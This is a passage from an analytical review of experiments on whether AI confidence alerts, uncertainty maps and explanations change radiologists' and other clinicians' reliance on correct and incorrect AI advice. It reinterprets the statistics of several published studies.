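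The table also casts doubt on the prediction that high-confidence alerts would not affect accuracy when the AI was wrong. A general increase in reliance would do the most harm in those cases, because nearly all the radiologists start with a correct answer that they could abandon. Across all nine X-rays, the expected benefit of the low-confidence alert (2.5 more correct answers among the 33 radiologists) would cancel out the expected harm of the high-confidence alert (2.5 fewer), so overall accuracy could have shown no effect even if both alerts had changed behaviour as intended.

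The experiment had 33 matched pairs of readings, far too few for a good chance of detecting an effect of this size. Suppose that, when the AI is wrong, radiologists keep 80% of their correct answers without the low-confidence alert and 90% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference after the Bonferroni correction, researchers would need about 560 pairs if the two readings in each pair were independent. They would need a little over 200 if the two readings differed in only 15% of pairs, as in the reconstruction for the high-confidence alert when the AI was wrong.

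### Does an alert add anything to a percentage?

The second premise of the argument for anomaly alerts is that an alert adds something to what is already on the screen. The experiment tests this fairly directly, because the radiologists saw the AI's confidence and a graphic to help them understand it in both sets, and the only intended difference between the sets was the alert.

Radensky and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have had no significant effect because the flagged figures were already obviously extreme. Anyone who knows the scale can see without an alert that 99% is high and 51% is low. A physician in the earlier interviews made a similar point about an alert at 97%: "Confidence of 97% said the same thing to me."

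They propose testing alerts on models whose confidence varies differently. If 78% confidence were unusually high for a model, a radiologist might not realise this without an alert. But it isn't obvious that the alert should make her trust the answer more. If the model is calibrated, its answers at 78% are right 78% of the time, however rare they are. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time has no more reason to defer to such an answer after learning that the model is seldom so confident. The alert would help her only if the model's confidence understated its accuracy, so that answers at 78% were right much more often than that.

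More generally, anyone who knows the displayed figure and the cut-off can work out whether a confidence alert will appear, so the alert adds no information about the patient or the AI's answer. It can still help readers who would have overlooked the figure or who don't know how to interpret it.

The radiologists in the experiment were unlikely to overlook the AI's confidence figure or misread its scale, because they had just completed a tutorial on the scale and the form showed them one X-ray at a time with a short AI suggestion. In a busy department, a radiologist may glance past the figure or use programs with different scales. For instance, Baltay and colleagues displayed confidence on a scale that starts at 0%, so a model output of 0.75 appeared as 50%. The software in Radensky and colleagues' interviews, with its threshold at 0.5, would have displayed the same output as 75%. An alert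 could prevent a mix-up, but a consistent scale would too.

Their next suggestion, that the X-rays were too easy, has the best support in the data, since the radiologists were usually right before they saw the AI's answer. Someone who clearly sees pneumonia will probably say so even if the AI wrongly answers "no pneumonia", whether that answer comes with 51% confidence, a low-confidence alert or neither. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* provides some indirect support, because it found that radiologists who were less accurate without AI tended to improve more with it. This finding compares radiologists, not easy and hard X-rays, and concerns AI assistance in general, but it fits the idea that people gain little from advice when they are already nearly always right.

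Radensky and colleagues recommend using X-rays that experts agree on but consider difficult. These will probably be hard to find, because the experts in their study disagreed about so many of the original 92. Researchers could instead get the correct diagnosis from another source, such as a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray. They could then include X-rays that experts disagree on, where a radiologist is most likely to need help.

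Finally, the shortened alerts may have been too subtle. The attention checks came before the first X-ray, so they can't show whether participants noticed the alerts. A follow-up experiment could ask participants at the end which X-rays had an alert, or record where they looked.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the X-rays were too easy, the same alerts should work on harder ones. If the alerts were too subtle, more prominent ones should work even on the same X-rays, at least for readers who would otherwise have followed the AI. If the alerts merely repeated the confidence figure, neither harder X-rays nor more prominent alerts would help much, but an alert shown without the figure might still influence readers. An experiment could compare four displays: the figure alone, the alert alone, both, and neither. Radensky and colleagues tested only two of these, the figure alone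 and the figure with the alert.

### Untested alerts and later work

The null result applies only to confidence alerts shown next to a confidence figure. The radiologists saw no alerts for unusual inputs or unusual explanations, which a reader could not work out from the confidence figure. The Stanford monitor for haemorrhage detection also gives warnings that a reader could not work out from a confidence figure, but Fang and colleagues did not test them on radiologists.

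The experiment also didn't include other physicians, who had shown more interest in the alerts. They would probably have made more errors for the AI to correct, so the radiologists' results don't show whether the alerts would help or harm these physicians.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a direct follow-up testing how anomaly alerts affect radiologists' accuracy. Radensky has also worked on confidence signals in conversational recommender systems, which suggest items to a user during a chat. That work also concerns trust and reliance, but users of these systems choose according to their own tastes, so there is usually no correct answer to score their choices against.

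## Whether people act on a warning that the AI may be wrong

Too few of the 33 radiologists changed their answers to show whether a confidence alert affects behaviour. Evidence for the third premise, that readers who see an alert change how far they follow the AI, therefore comes from experiments with other people and other displays. These displays showed a low probability, a score for how familiar the input was, or a map of the model's uncertainty. They give much the same information as an anomaly alert, but they appear on every case, not only unusual ones. In several experiments people treated doubtful advice differently from ordinary advice, though it is less clear that the display was the reason. Sometimes trust seems to have risen whether or not the AI deserved it.

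### Wrong advice that looks abnormal

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. People find both tasks hard. Participants answered some questions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation plus four short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy and its output for the image in question. The recommendations came from real models, but the researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

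Half of the wrong recommendations came with a sign that the model might be wrong, and the rest looked normal. In the animal task, the sign was that the model gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. The model chose among 1,000 kinds of object, so it had given most of its probability to things other than the two animals. In the crowd task, the sign was that one or both photographs were dark, blurry or spoiled by artefacts.

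| Recommendation | Rejected, animals | Rejected, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Wrong, looks normal | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong, looks abnormal | 28.4% | 40.6% |

In both tasks, participants rejected abnormal advice more often than normal advice, by a statistically significant margin. But they accepted the abnormal wrong advice 72% of the time for animals and 59% for crowds. On the questions with wrong recommendations, people working alone were right 58% of the time for animals and 71% for crowds. With the advice, this fell to 22% and 35%.

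Assuming that nobody abandoned an answer the AI confirmed, these averages also roughly show how well participants told good advice from bad. In the animal task, participants kept about 38% of the correct answers they would have given without advice when the advice was wrong (21.9 out of 58.0), and corrected about 77% of the errors they would have made when it was right. In the crowd task, the figures were 50% and 65%. These correspond to Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. In both tasks they add up to 1.15, slightly more than the 1 expected of people who can't tell good advice from bad.

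The difference between normal and abnormal advice may have little to do with any warning. The table averages over everyone who saw a recommendation, including people who saw no videos. In the animal task, only people who saw the video about the model's output learned of the low probabilities, so the rest had only the image to judge by. An image that is hard for a neural network may look odd to people too, or may happen to be easy for them. Suresh and colleagues checked that questions with correct and wrong recommendations were about equally hard without advice, but they don't report the same check for questions with normal and abnormal recommendations.

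A larger experiment shows how this kind of difference can arise without a warning. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three datasets. Two involved predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release, and the third involved guessing a person's profession from a biography. They trained the models for the first two on defendants in their mid-twenties or older, then tested them on younger defendants as well. For the third, they trained the model on longer biographies and added shorter ones to the test. The displays they describe showed the AI's prediction and highlighted the features behind it, but did not mark the unfamiliar cases.

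Participants agreed with the AI about ten percentage points less often on younger defendants than on older ones. In the pretrial dataset, they were also less likely to agree with its wrong predictions when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong, but one of the six groups never saw the AI's predictions, and its answers also matched them less often on younger defendants. People's judgments evidently differed more from the model's predictions on young defendants than on older ones, which lowers agreement even if nobody notices that a case is unusual for the model.

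With the biographies, however, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on the short ones, perhaps because they had less text to base their own opinion on. Rejecting the AI on unfamiliar cases would not have helped much either. People working alone were right about 55.9% of the young defendants in the pretrial dataset, compared with 55.0% for the AI, so a warning that made everyone ignore the AI would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the short biographies, it would have lowered their accuracy by eight points.

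### When the low figure is on the screen

The videos in Suresh and colleagues' experiment test a warning more directly, because only some participants saw the model's low probabilities. Participants who watched the video about the model's output followed wrong advice that looked abnormal slightly more often than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the wrong advice looked normal, participants who watched any of the four videos agreed with it significantly more often. Watching was partly voluntary, so people already inclined to take the AI seriously may have watched more. But agreement also rose when the videos were compulsory, by 8 percentage points for crowds (p = 0.007) and a non-significant 3.7 points for animals.

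None of the videos made participants more accurate on questions with wrong advice. The video about the model's accuracy had no visible effect on calibration either. It gave figures between 72% and 93%, depending on the set of images, and participants who watched it did not trust the more accurate models more.

The effect of the low probabilities may depend on whether people know how to interpret them. Suresh and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning and divided them into five groups. In the three groups with better mathematics, participants who had watched the output video were more likely to reject abnormal advice about animals than those who had not, while in the two groups with weaker mathematics they were less likely to. One would expect this if a low probability warns only people who understand it, and others see a technical display that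 makes the system look impressive.

But the evidence for this is weak. In the animal task, the difference was significant in only one group, 31 people with better mathematics and a medium knowledge of machine learning (p = 0.043). In the crowd task, it was also significant in only one group, the 59 people who scored lowest on both mathematics and machine learning, and they became less likely to reject the advice (p = 0.0054). A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would require p < 0.005, which neither result meets. The crowd task is also a poor test of a warning, because the abnormality was in the photographs, while the video showed only the model's estimates of how many people were in each one, and those estimates might not have looked doubtful.

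A separate comparison gives somewhat stronger evidence that mathematics matters. Among participants with medium knowledge of machine learning, those who were better at mathematics did better on questions with wrong advice when they had to watch all the videos (p = 0.0096), but the difference was not significant when they saw only the recommendation. Self-assessment would be a poor way to find the people who can use such information, because more of the participants with low machine-learning scores called themselves experts than in either higher-scoring group.

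These participants had some reason to follow the AI. They were right about the animals only 59% of the time on their own, the videos put the model's accuracy at 72% or higher, and they got no feedback that would have shown them half of the advice was wrong. Radiologists have more skill to rely on and more reason to insist on their own answers.

Medical experts can also accept wrong answers that come with an uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score, and asked them to rate how much they agreed with the classification. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

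The 12 responses in which experts accepted a wrong answer don't show whether the experts ignored a warning. Three of the six wrong answers had a high uncertainty score and three had a low one, so only 15 of the 30 responses concerned an answer with a warning. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 were among those 15. The experts could have rejected every wrong answer with high uncertainty and accepted 12 of the 15 with low uncertainty, in which case the high scores worked as intended and the low scores misled them. They could also have accepted 12 of the 15 answers that carried a warning. There was no group without scores, so even a full breakdown would not show how the scores affected the experts' decisions.

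The study also included no correct classifications with high uncertainty, so an expert could have rejected every high-uncertainty classification without making a mistake. In practice, some of those classifications would be correct. A test of whether warnings improve judgement needs correct and incorrect classifications at both high and low uncertainty.

### A familiarity score for lay users

Of these experiments, the user study by Park and colleagues comes closest to testing an alert for unusual input, because its score came from an out-of-distribution detector. They recruited 192 people online and showed them simulated results from three health-screening programs, for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Most ordinary inputs scored 90 or above out of 100. Participants read in the instructions that a score near 0 meant the system had probably never seen similar data.

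Each participant judged 24 results, half with the score and half without. Half of the inputs were unfamiliar to the model. Participants rated how much they trusted each result, from "not at all" to "extremely", and said whether they would make a medical decision based on it, such as going to see a doctor about skin cancer. Park and colleagues compared the answers with and without the score using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reported the size of each effect as a correlation, r. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

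| Results compared | Effect on trust (r) | Effect on willingness to act (r) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| Familiar input, high score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unfamiliar input, low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Positive result | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative result | 0.393 | 0.100 |

The score affected trust about twice as much as it affected willingness to act. All the effects were statistically significant, although the effect on willingness to act on negative results was small (p = 0.026).

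Park and colleagues report that participants trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low, as an alert should lead them to do. But they do not report average ratings, and their effect sizes suggest that the score raised trust for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When two halves of a dataset are about the same size, the overall effect is roughly the average of their effects, with a decrease counted as negative. If the score had raised trust in familiar inputs (0.475) and lowered it for unfamiliar ones (−0.317), the overall effect would be about 0.08. The reported overall effect is 0.393, almost exactly the 0.396 that would result if trust had risen for both. Similarly, the overall effect on willingness to act is 0.178, compared with 0.179 if both halves moved in the same direction and 0.02 if they moved in opposite directions.

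Park and colleagues may have reversed the sign for low scores, so that any change in the desired direction counted as positive. But they don't describe doing this, and they write that trust was generally higher with the score than without it. If they did not reverse the sign, participants trusted the results more even when a low score indicated that the input was unlike the training data. Average ratings for each kind of input would show whether low scores raised or lowered trust.

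The effect on willingness to act is also hard to interpret. A person who sees a doctor after a "malignant" result is following the program, but one who does so after a "benign" result may distrust it. If the question was the same in both cases, a warning that worked perfectly would make people more willing to see a doctor after a benign result and perhaps less willing after a malignant one. A doctor's visit may also be sensible in either case, so the answers can't be used to judge whether participants relied on the program appropriately.

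The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants knew that the skin lesions and lung sounds were not their own, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. Park and colleagues note that people may have spent less time on their answers than they would in real life, and that real health decisions also depend on how serious a condition seems and what a person expects to gain by acting.

Park and colleagues did not assign the scores at random. Low scores always appeared with unfamiliar inputs, and participants could often see that something was wrong with these. A person who distrusts a skin-cancer result for an unsuitable picture may be reacting to the picture, the score or both. The researchers suggest randomising the scores in future work. Sometimes showing a clear photograph of a mole with a score of 5, and an unsuitable picture with a score of 95, would help separate the effect of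 the score from that of the image.

Participants had some idea of which inputs the programs could handle. After seeing the results for each program, they picked from five examples the ones that should get a high score. Their choices matched the correct ones with a Jaccard index of 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. This index divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in either, so if three examples were correct, someone who picked all three and one wrong one would score 0.75. Park and colleagues regard this as learning from the scores. But they did not test participants beforehand, and many people may have already known that a skin-cancer program needs a picture of a skin lesion.

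### More trust, and faster reviews

Physicians' trust can also rise when a display shows where the AI is unsure. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a model that outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. To estimate its uncertainty, they ran it many times with a random selection of its units switched off and measured how much the outlines varied, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. A coloured map then showed the physician where the model was unsure. The model's errors rose with its uncertainty, from 2.1% of pixels misclassified in the third of test cases with the lowest uncertainty to 18.4% in the third with the highest.

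Nine physicians reviewed 30 cases each, 15 with the AI's outline alone and 15 with the uncertainty map added. Duan and colleagues chose ten cases with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones.

| Measure | Outline alone | With uncertainty map | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.021 |
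| Review time | 45.2 s | 38.6 s | 0.018 |

Whether this is an improvement depends on which outlines the physicians came to trust more. The map may have raised their trust in the 20 good and middling outlines by an average of 0.9 points on the five-point scale and left their trust in the ten poor ones unchanged, which would produce the average rise of 0.6. But trust could equally have risen by 0.6 on all 30, including the poor outlines that a surgeon should not rely on. Duan and colleagues report only the average, although they deliberately included cases of different quality and could have reported trust separately for each group.

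The quality ratings give some reason to suspect a general rise. Physicians rated the outlines higher when the map was present, even though the map does not change the outlines. They may have underrated the good outlines until the map correctly reassured them, or the map may have made the whole system seem more sophisticated. If physicians had mainly used the map to find errors, one might expect them to rate the poor outlines lower than before, and ratings of the good ones would have had to rise even more to raise the average.

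The shorter review times are just as ambiguous. The map may have directed physicians to the few places that needed checking, which would save time without making the review less thorough. Or physicians may have stopped looking carefully wherever the map indicated low uncertainty. They rated the outlines but did not correct them, so it is unknown how many errors they would have caught. The map highlighted the erroneous area in four of the five cases where the AI failed most clearly, but this 80% measures the map's accuracy and doesn't show that physicians noticed the errors.

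Residents started with the lowest trust and gained the most, rising from 2.8 to 3.7, while associate chief physicians gained the least, rising from 3.5 to 3.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty information is more valuable to less experienced physicians. With only three physicians at each level, they treat this as a hypothesis to test. The study does not show which level of trust was appropriate.

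Explanations can have a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' study, experts rated a classification, then saw which parts of the image contributed to the model's uncertainty and said whether this changed their confidence in the classification. On balance, they became more confident in correct answers and less confident in wrong answers with high uncertainty. But in four instances, the explanation increased their confidence in a wrong answer with low uncertainty. Each time, the experts said that the model's sources of uncertainty matched their own. They seem to have taken a sensible explanation of the uncertainty as a sign that the answer was sensible too. Similarly, one physician in Radensky and colleagues' interviews trusted the AI more because it disclosed a fault.

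Information that contains no warning can also make a system more appealing without making its users more accurate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. On both sets of defendants, these participants found the AI's help more useful than those with a fixed explanation did, but they were no more accurate and agreed with its wrong predictions no less often. Suresh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which more detailed explanations led physicians to trust a system more even when its suggestions were wrong.

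A rise in average trust can be appropriate, because most cases don't need a warning. Suppose a display marks 5% of cases as doubtful. If trust falls by one point on these and rises by 0.2 on the rest, average trust rises by 0.14, and the display is working as intended. But average trust would rise by the same amount if the display raised trust by 0.14 on every case, including the doubtful ones.

### When a warning changes a decision

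To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need each person's answer before and after the warning. The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues recorded both. In the sessions with AI, each student marked the features they could see, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The program then displayed the AI's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap, and the student gave a final diagnosis and a second confidence rating. The researchers chose the 50 images so that, by the dataset's labels, the AI was right on 35 and wrong on 15.

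Researchers can use this design to count how often students switched to the AI's answer at each level of displayed confidence. If students responded to the displayed confidence, they should have switched less often when it was low. But the confidence appeared together with the prediction and the heatmap, so the design can't isolate its effect. Low confidence may also coincide with an ambiguous image or a strange heatmap, and students could react to those instead. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to hide the confidence in a random half of the cases and compare how often students switched on the same images with and without it.

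They would also need to know when the AI was right. Baltay and colleagues found that the direction of the remaining over-reliance depended on how they treated the 23 images their panel judged indeterminate. A model is probably least confident about such images, so low-confidence warnings are especially hard to evaluate.

Despite these gaps, the experiments suggest when a warning is likely to change a decision. It helps if people have a reasonable answer of their own to return to. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, participants were better at judging crowds than animals. By the rough estimate above, when the advice was wrong, they kept 50% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given about crowds, compared with 38% for animals. It probably also helps if people can see what is wrong, as with a dark photograph, or if they understand what a low probability means. Otherwise, extra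 information about the AI seems to increase trust in its answers more or less regardless of whether they are right.

An alert that a child's X-ray is unusual input for the AI could meet both conditions for a paediatric radiologist. A low-confidence alert may not, because images for which the AI's confidence is low can also be hard for the radiologist to read.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether a rare alert would also raise trust in general. The videos and uncertainty maps appeared with both good and bad advice, so people could come to see them as a feature of a trustworthy system. A message that appears on one case in 20 stands out more and gives the reader something specific to doubt. It might still raise trust in the other 19 cases, which an experiment that measured only reactions to the flagged cases would not detect.

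## Radiologists compared with other clinicians

When an alert makes radiologists doubt the AI's reading of a chest X-ray, they can usually fall back on a good reading of their own. Other physicians, who told Radensky and colleagues in interviews that they wanted all four alerts, are less likely to be able to. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether anomaly alerts change non-radiologists' accuracy. The evidence therefore comes from experiments on how more and less expert readers use an AI's answers, explanations and confidence. Less expert readers often gain more from the answers, but they seem worse at noticing which ones are wrong.

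### Who gains from the AI's answers

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* studied inexperienced residents who looked for fractures on children's X-rays. On their own, the residents diagnosed 87.5% of patients correctly. With the AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and gave up a right one in 1.5%. They therefore corrected about a third of their errors and abandoned fewer than one in 50 of their correct diagnoses.

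In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the three junior readers were a radiologist with two years' experience and two emergency physicians. Their average AUROC rose from 73.5% to 81.8% with AI. The two senior radiologists started above 86% and gained less. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compared readers by experience across 13 studies. In several of them, the less experienced readers gained more, though many of the groups had only one reader.

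These gains are unsurprising, because less expert readers make more errors that the AI can correct. The gains don't show whether these readers can tell when to ignore the AI.

### Chest X-ray advice from an AI or a colleague

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

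Participants rated the advice on 7-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the same source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI (p = 0.001), while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, so the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not measurably change how well they used its advice.

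Wrong advice had a much larger effect. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues also report how many participants rejected both, one or neither of their two pieces of wrong advice. Together, these figures imply roughly how often each group accepted good and bad advice:

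| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (inferred) | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice (inferred) | 50% | 62% |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected neither | 28% | 42% |

Over all eight cases, radiologists accepted about 80% of the advice and the other physicians about 72%. The groups differed more in how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Radiologists were 40 percentage points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, compared with 13 for the other physicians. Radiologists also rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower.

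Even so, radiologists accepted half of the wrong advice. Accuracy depended especially on the advice in two cases where the disease was in a place that readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A reader who doesn't think to look there is unlikely to notice that the advice is wrong.

The experiment probably encouraged reliance, because participants saw the advice before they committed to a diagnosis. Nobody read the cases without advice, so the experiment could not measure how many wrong answers the advice caused. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia might have made the same mistake without the advice.

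Both groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a system that communicates its uncertainty could help when physicians follow wrong advice despite having some doubt. An alert might therefore work for non-radiologists by reinforcing that doubt, but the experiment did not include an alert or a confidence figure.

A follow-up by much of the same team, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians only correct advice, sometimes with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the image. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). Although only the first result is significant, this doesn't establish that non-radiologists benefited more. The gains differ by only 2.3 points, and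 the reported p-values imply a margin of error of about seven points for that difference. The radiologists also had less room to improve. With wrong advice, the same arrows might have led either group to accept more errors.

### Displayed confidence in a larger experiment

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues that included confidence figures. It is the most closely related larger test of displayed confidence in chest radiography. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most were residents, with a median of three years in practice.

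Each physician opened the X-ray, then saw advice from a simulated AI called ChestAId, which they could accept, modify or reject. The researchers used the same eight cases as Gaube and colleagues, again with six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Each suggestion came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, and the researchers treated 65–79% as low and 80–94% as high.

They also randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation showed a typical example of the suggested disease from the training data, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

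| | Local explanation (box) | Global explanation (example) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes made physicians more accurate when the AI was right (adjusted p < 0.001). When the AI was wrong, the difference was small and not significant, but only a quarter of the readings involved wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a harmful effect. Over all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with examples. Accepting every suggestion from the simulated AI would have been right about 75% of the time, so physicians who saw boxes were on average barely more accurate than the AI alone, and those who saw examples were less accurate.

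Accuracy with wrong advice was even lower than in the earlier experiment with the same cases, where both groups combined were right 44% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct, whereas the later experiment required the physician to give the right diagnosis.

The researchers also measured what they called simple trust, which is how quickly a physician's diagnosis moved towards or away from the AI's advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe it as "reliance without verification", but physicians may have checked the advice faster because the box showed them where to look. A stronger sign of poor checking is that physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice and still accepted most of the errors.

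The confidence figure mattered in combination with the explanation and the physician's specialty. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a right diagnosis were with a box than with an example, when the AI was right:

| | Low confidence (65–79%) | High confidence (80–94%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Other physicians | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |

Non-radiologists benefited from boxes only when confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found a box with high confidence especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of an example with low confidence. If so, a high-confidence alert might help non-radiologists accept correct answers. But the table compares the two explanations at each confidence level, not how much more often either group followed the AI at 90%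 than at 70%.

The researchers also changed the explanations to match the confidence percentage. High-confidence boxes fitted the disease more tightly, and high-confidence examples were more typical of it. Non-radiologists may therefore have responded to the more precise boxes and paid little attention to the percentage. The confidence level had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their own diagnosis.

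Every case in this experiment had a confidence figure, but no figure was marked as unusual, so the experiment did not test anomaly alerts. The figures also never fell below 60% or rose above 95%, the levels that triggered alerts in Radensky and colleagues' work. No group read the cases without a confidence figure, so the overall effect of showing one is unknown.

Most importantly, the researchers chose the confidence figures at random, so ChestAId was no more likely to be right at 94% than at 65%. A physician who sensibly relied on it more at 94% would have accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to confidence figures, but not whether reliable confidence figures would make them more accurate.

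It does support the earlier finding that radiologists react more strongly than other clinicians to the difference between good and bad advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful. Across the two experiments, which had different participants, the radiologists' reaction was about two and a half to three times as strong.

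### Experts who keep their own answers

Reporting radiographers in the UK are not radiologists, but their postgraduate training qualifies them to write diagnoses from certain images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 12 reporting radiographers X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. After giving their own answer, the radiographers saw a heatmap and then the AI's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology". They rated their trust from 0 to 5 and said whether the AI had changed their mind.

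The radiographers said the AI had changed their minds in only 2 of 216 responses, and that it might have in another 35. One reason is that they seldom disagreed with it. They reported outright disagreement in 23 responses and partial agreement in 46. Even if both changes of mind came from outright disagreements, the radiographers would have switched in only 9% of them.

Their trust was higher when the AI's heatmap or verdict matched their own reading, but it was unrelated to whether they would change their minds. Such trust can't help readers catch their own errors, because it is lowest when the AI disagrees with them, including when the AI is right. High-confidence alerts are meant to counter this tendency.

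The study can't show whether these radiographers were too stubborn, because the researchers had no independent diagnoses and used the radiographers' majority answer as the truth. If most of them missed a fracture that the AI detected, the study would have counted the AI as wrong. Agreement among the radiographers was also only fair (kappa = 0.23) on the six examinations that all 12 read.

### When AI makes readers surer of wrong answers

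Readers can use their own confidence to decide whether to overrule the AI only if they are more confident when they are right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how AI affects this relationship in dentistry. Six final-year students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists examined 369 tooth surfaces for early decay, first without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with software that marked suspected lesions. A panel of three experienced dental radiologists supplied the reference answers.

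| | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 59%, 60% | 95%, 97% |
| General dentists | 72%, 64% | 92%, 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 78%, 70% | 91%, 94% |
| AI alone | 55% | 99% |

The students became significantly better at detecting and grading decay (p = 0.039). The general dentists and dental radiologists showed no significant change in overall accuracy, but their errors shifted towards the software's pattern of few false positives and many missed lesions. On average, each of them missed about 12 more of the 152 diseased surfaces with AI than without it. The dental radiologists' greater expertise apparently did not stop them from overlooking lesions they could find on their own.

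Without AI, students, general dentists and dental radiologists were all more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With AI, they became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank among students and general dentists but remained clearer among dental radiologists. A student who is nearly as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones can't easily tell which to keep when she reconsiders them after a warning.

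This evidence is only suggestive. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues did not test statistically whether the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers narrowed; they describe the narrowing from plotted averages. Every participant used the AI in the later session, so practice may also have made them more confident. The software did not display a confidence level, and the researchers recommend adding an uncertainty map so that users can be more careful where its output is uncertain. They did not test whether such a map would restore the gap.

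### Skill and self-knowledge among radiologists

Self-knowledge also plays a role among radiologists. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, the reanalysis of 227 radiologists described earlier, measures calibration as the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy, where a smaller gap means better calibration. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points.

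AI raised average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate without AI gained 0.69 points more (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026). So the radiologists who gained most made more errors but were realistic about how often they made them.

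When each relationship is examined alone, the one for accuracy shrinks to 0.34 points (p = 0.052) and the one for calibration disappears. This pattern implies that more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, with a correlation of roughly 0.7. A likely reason is that, of two equally confident radiologists, the one who is right less often has the larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Radiologists with low accuracy but good calibration are therefore fairly unusual, leaving limited data for separating the two relationships.

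The calibration result is also fragile. It loses significance when each radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054), when the analysis uses a standard measure of calibration error (p = 0.24), and in several subgroups. The accuracy result holds up better, but not in every check.

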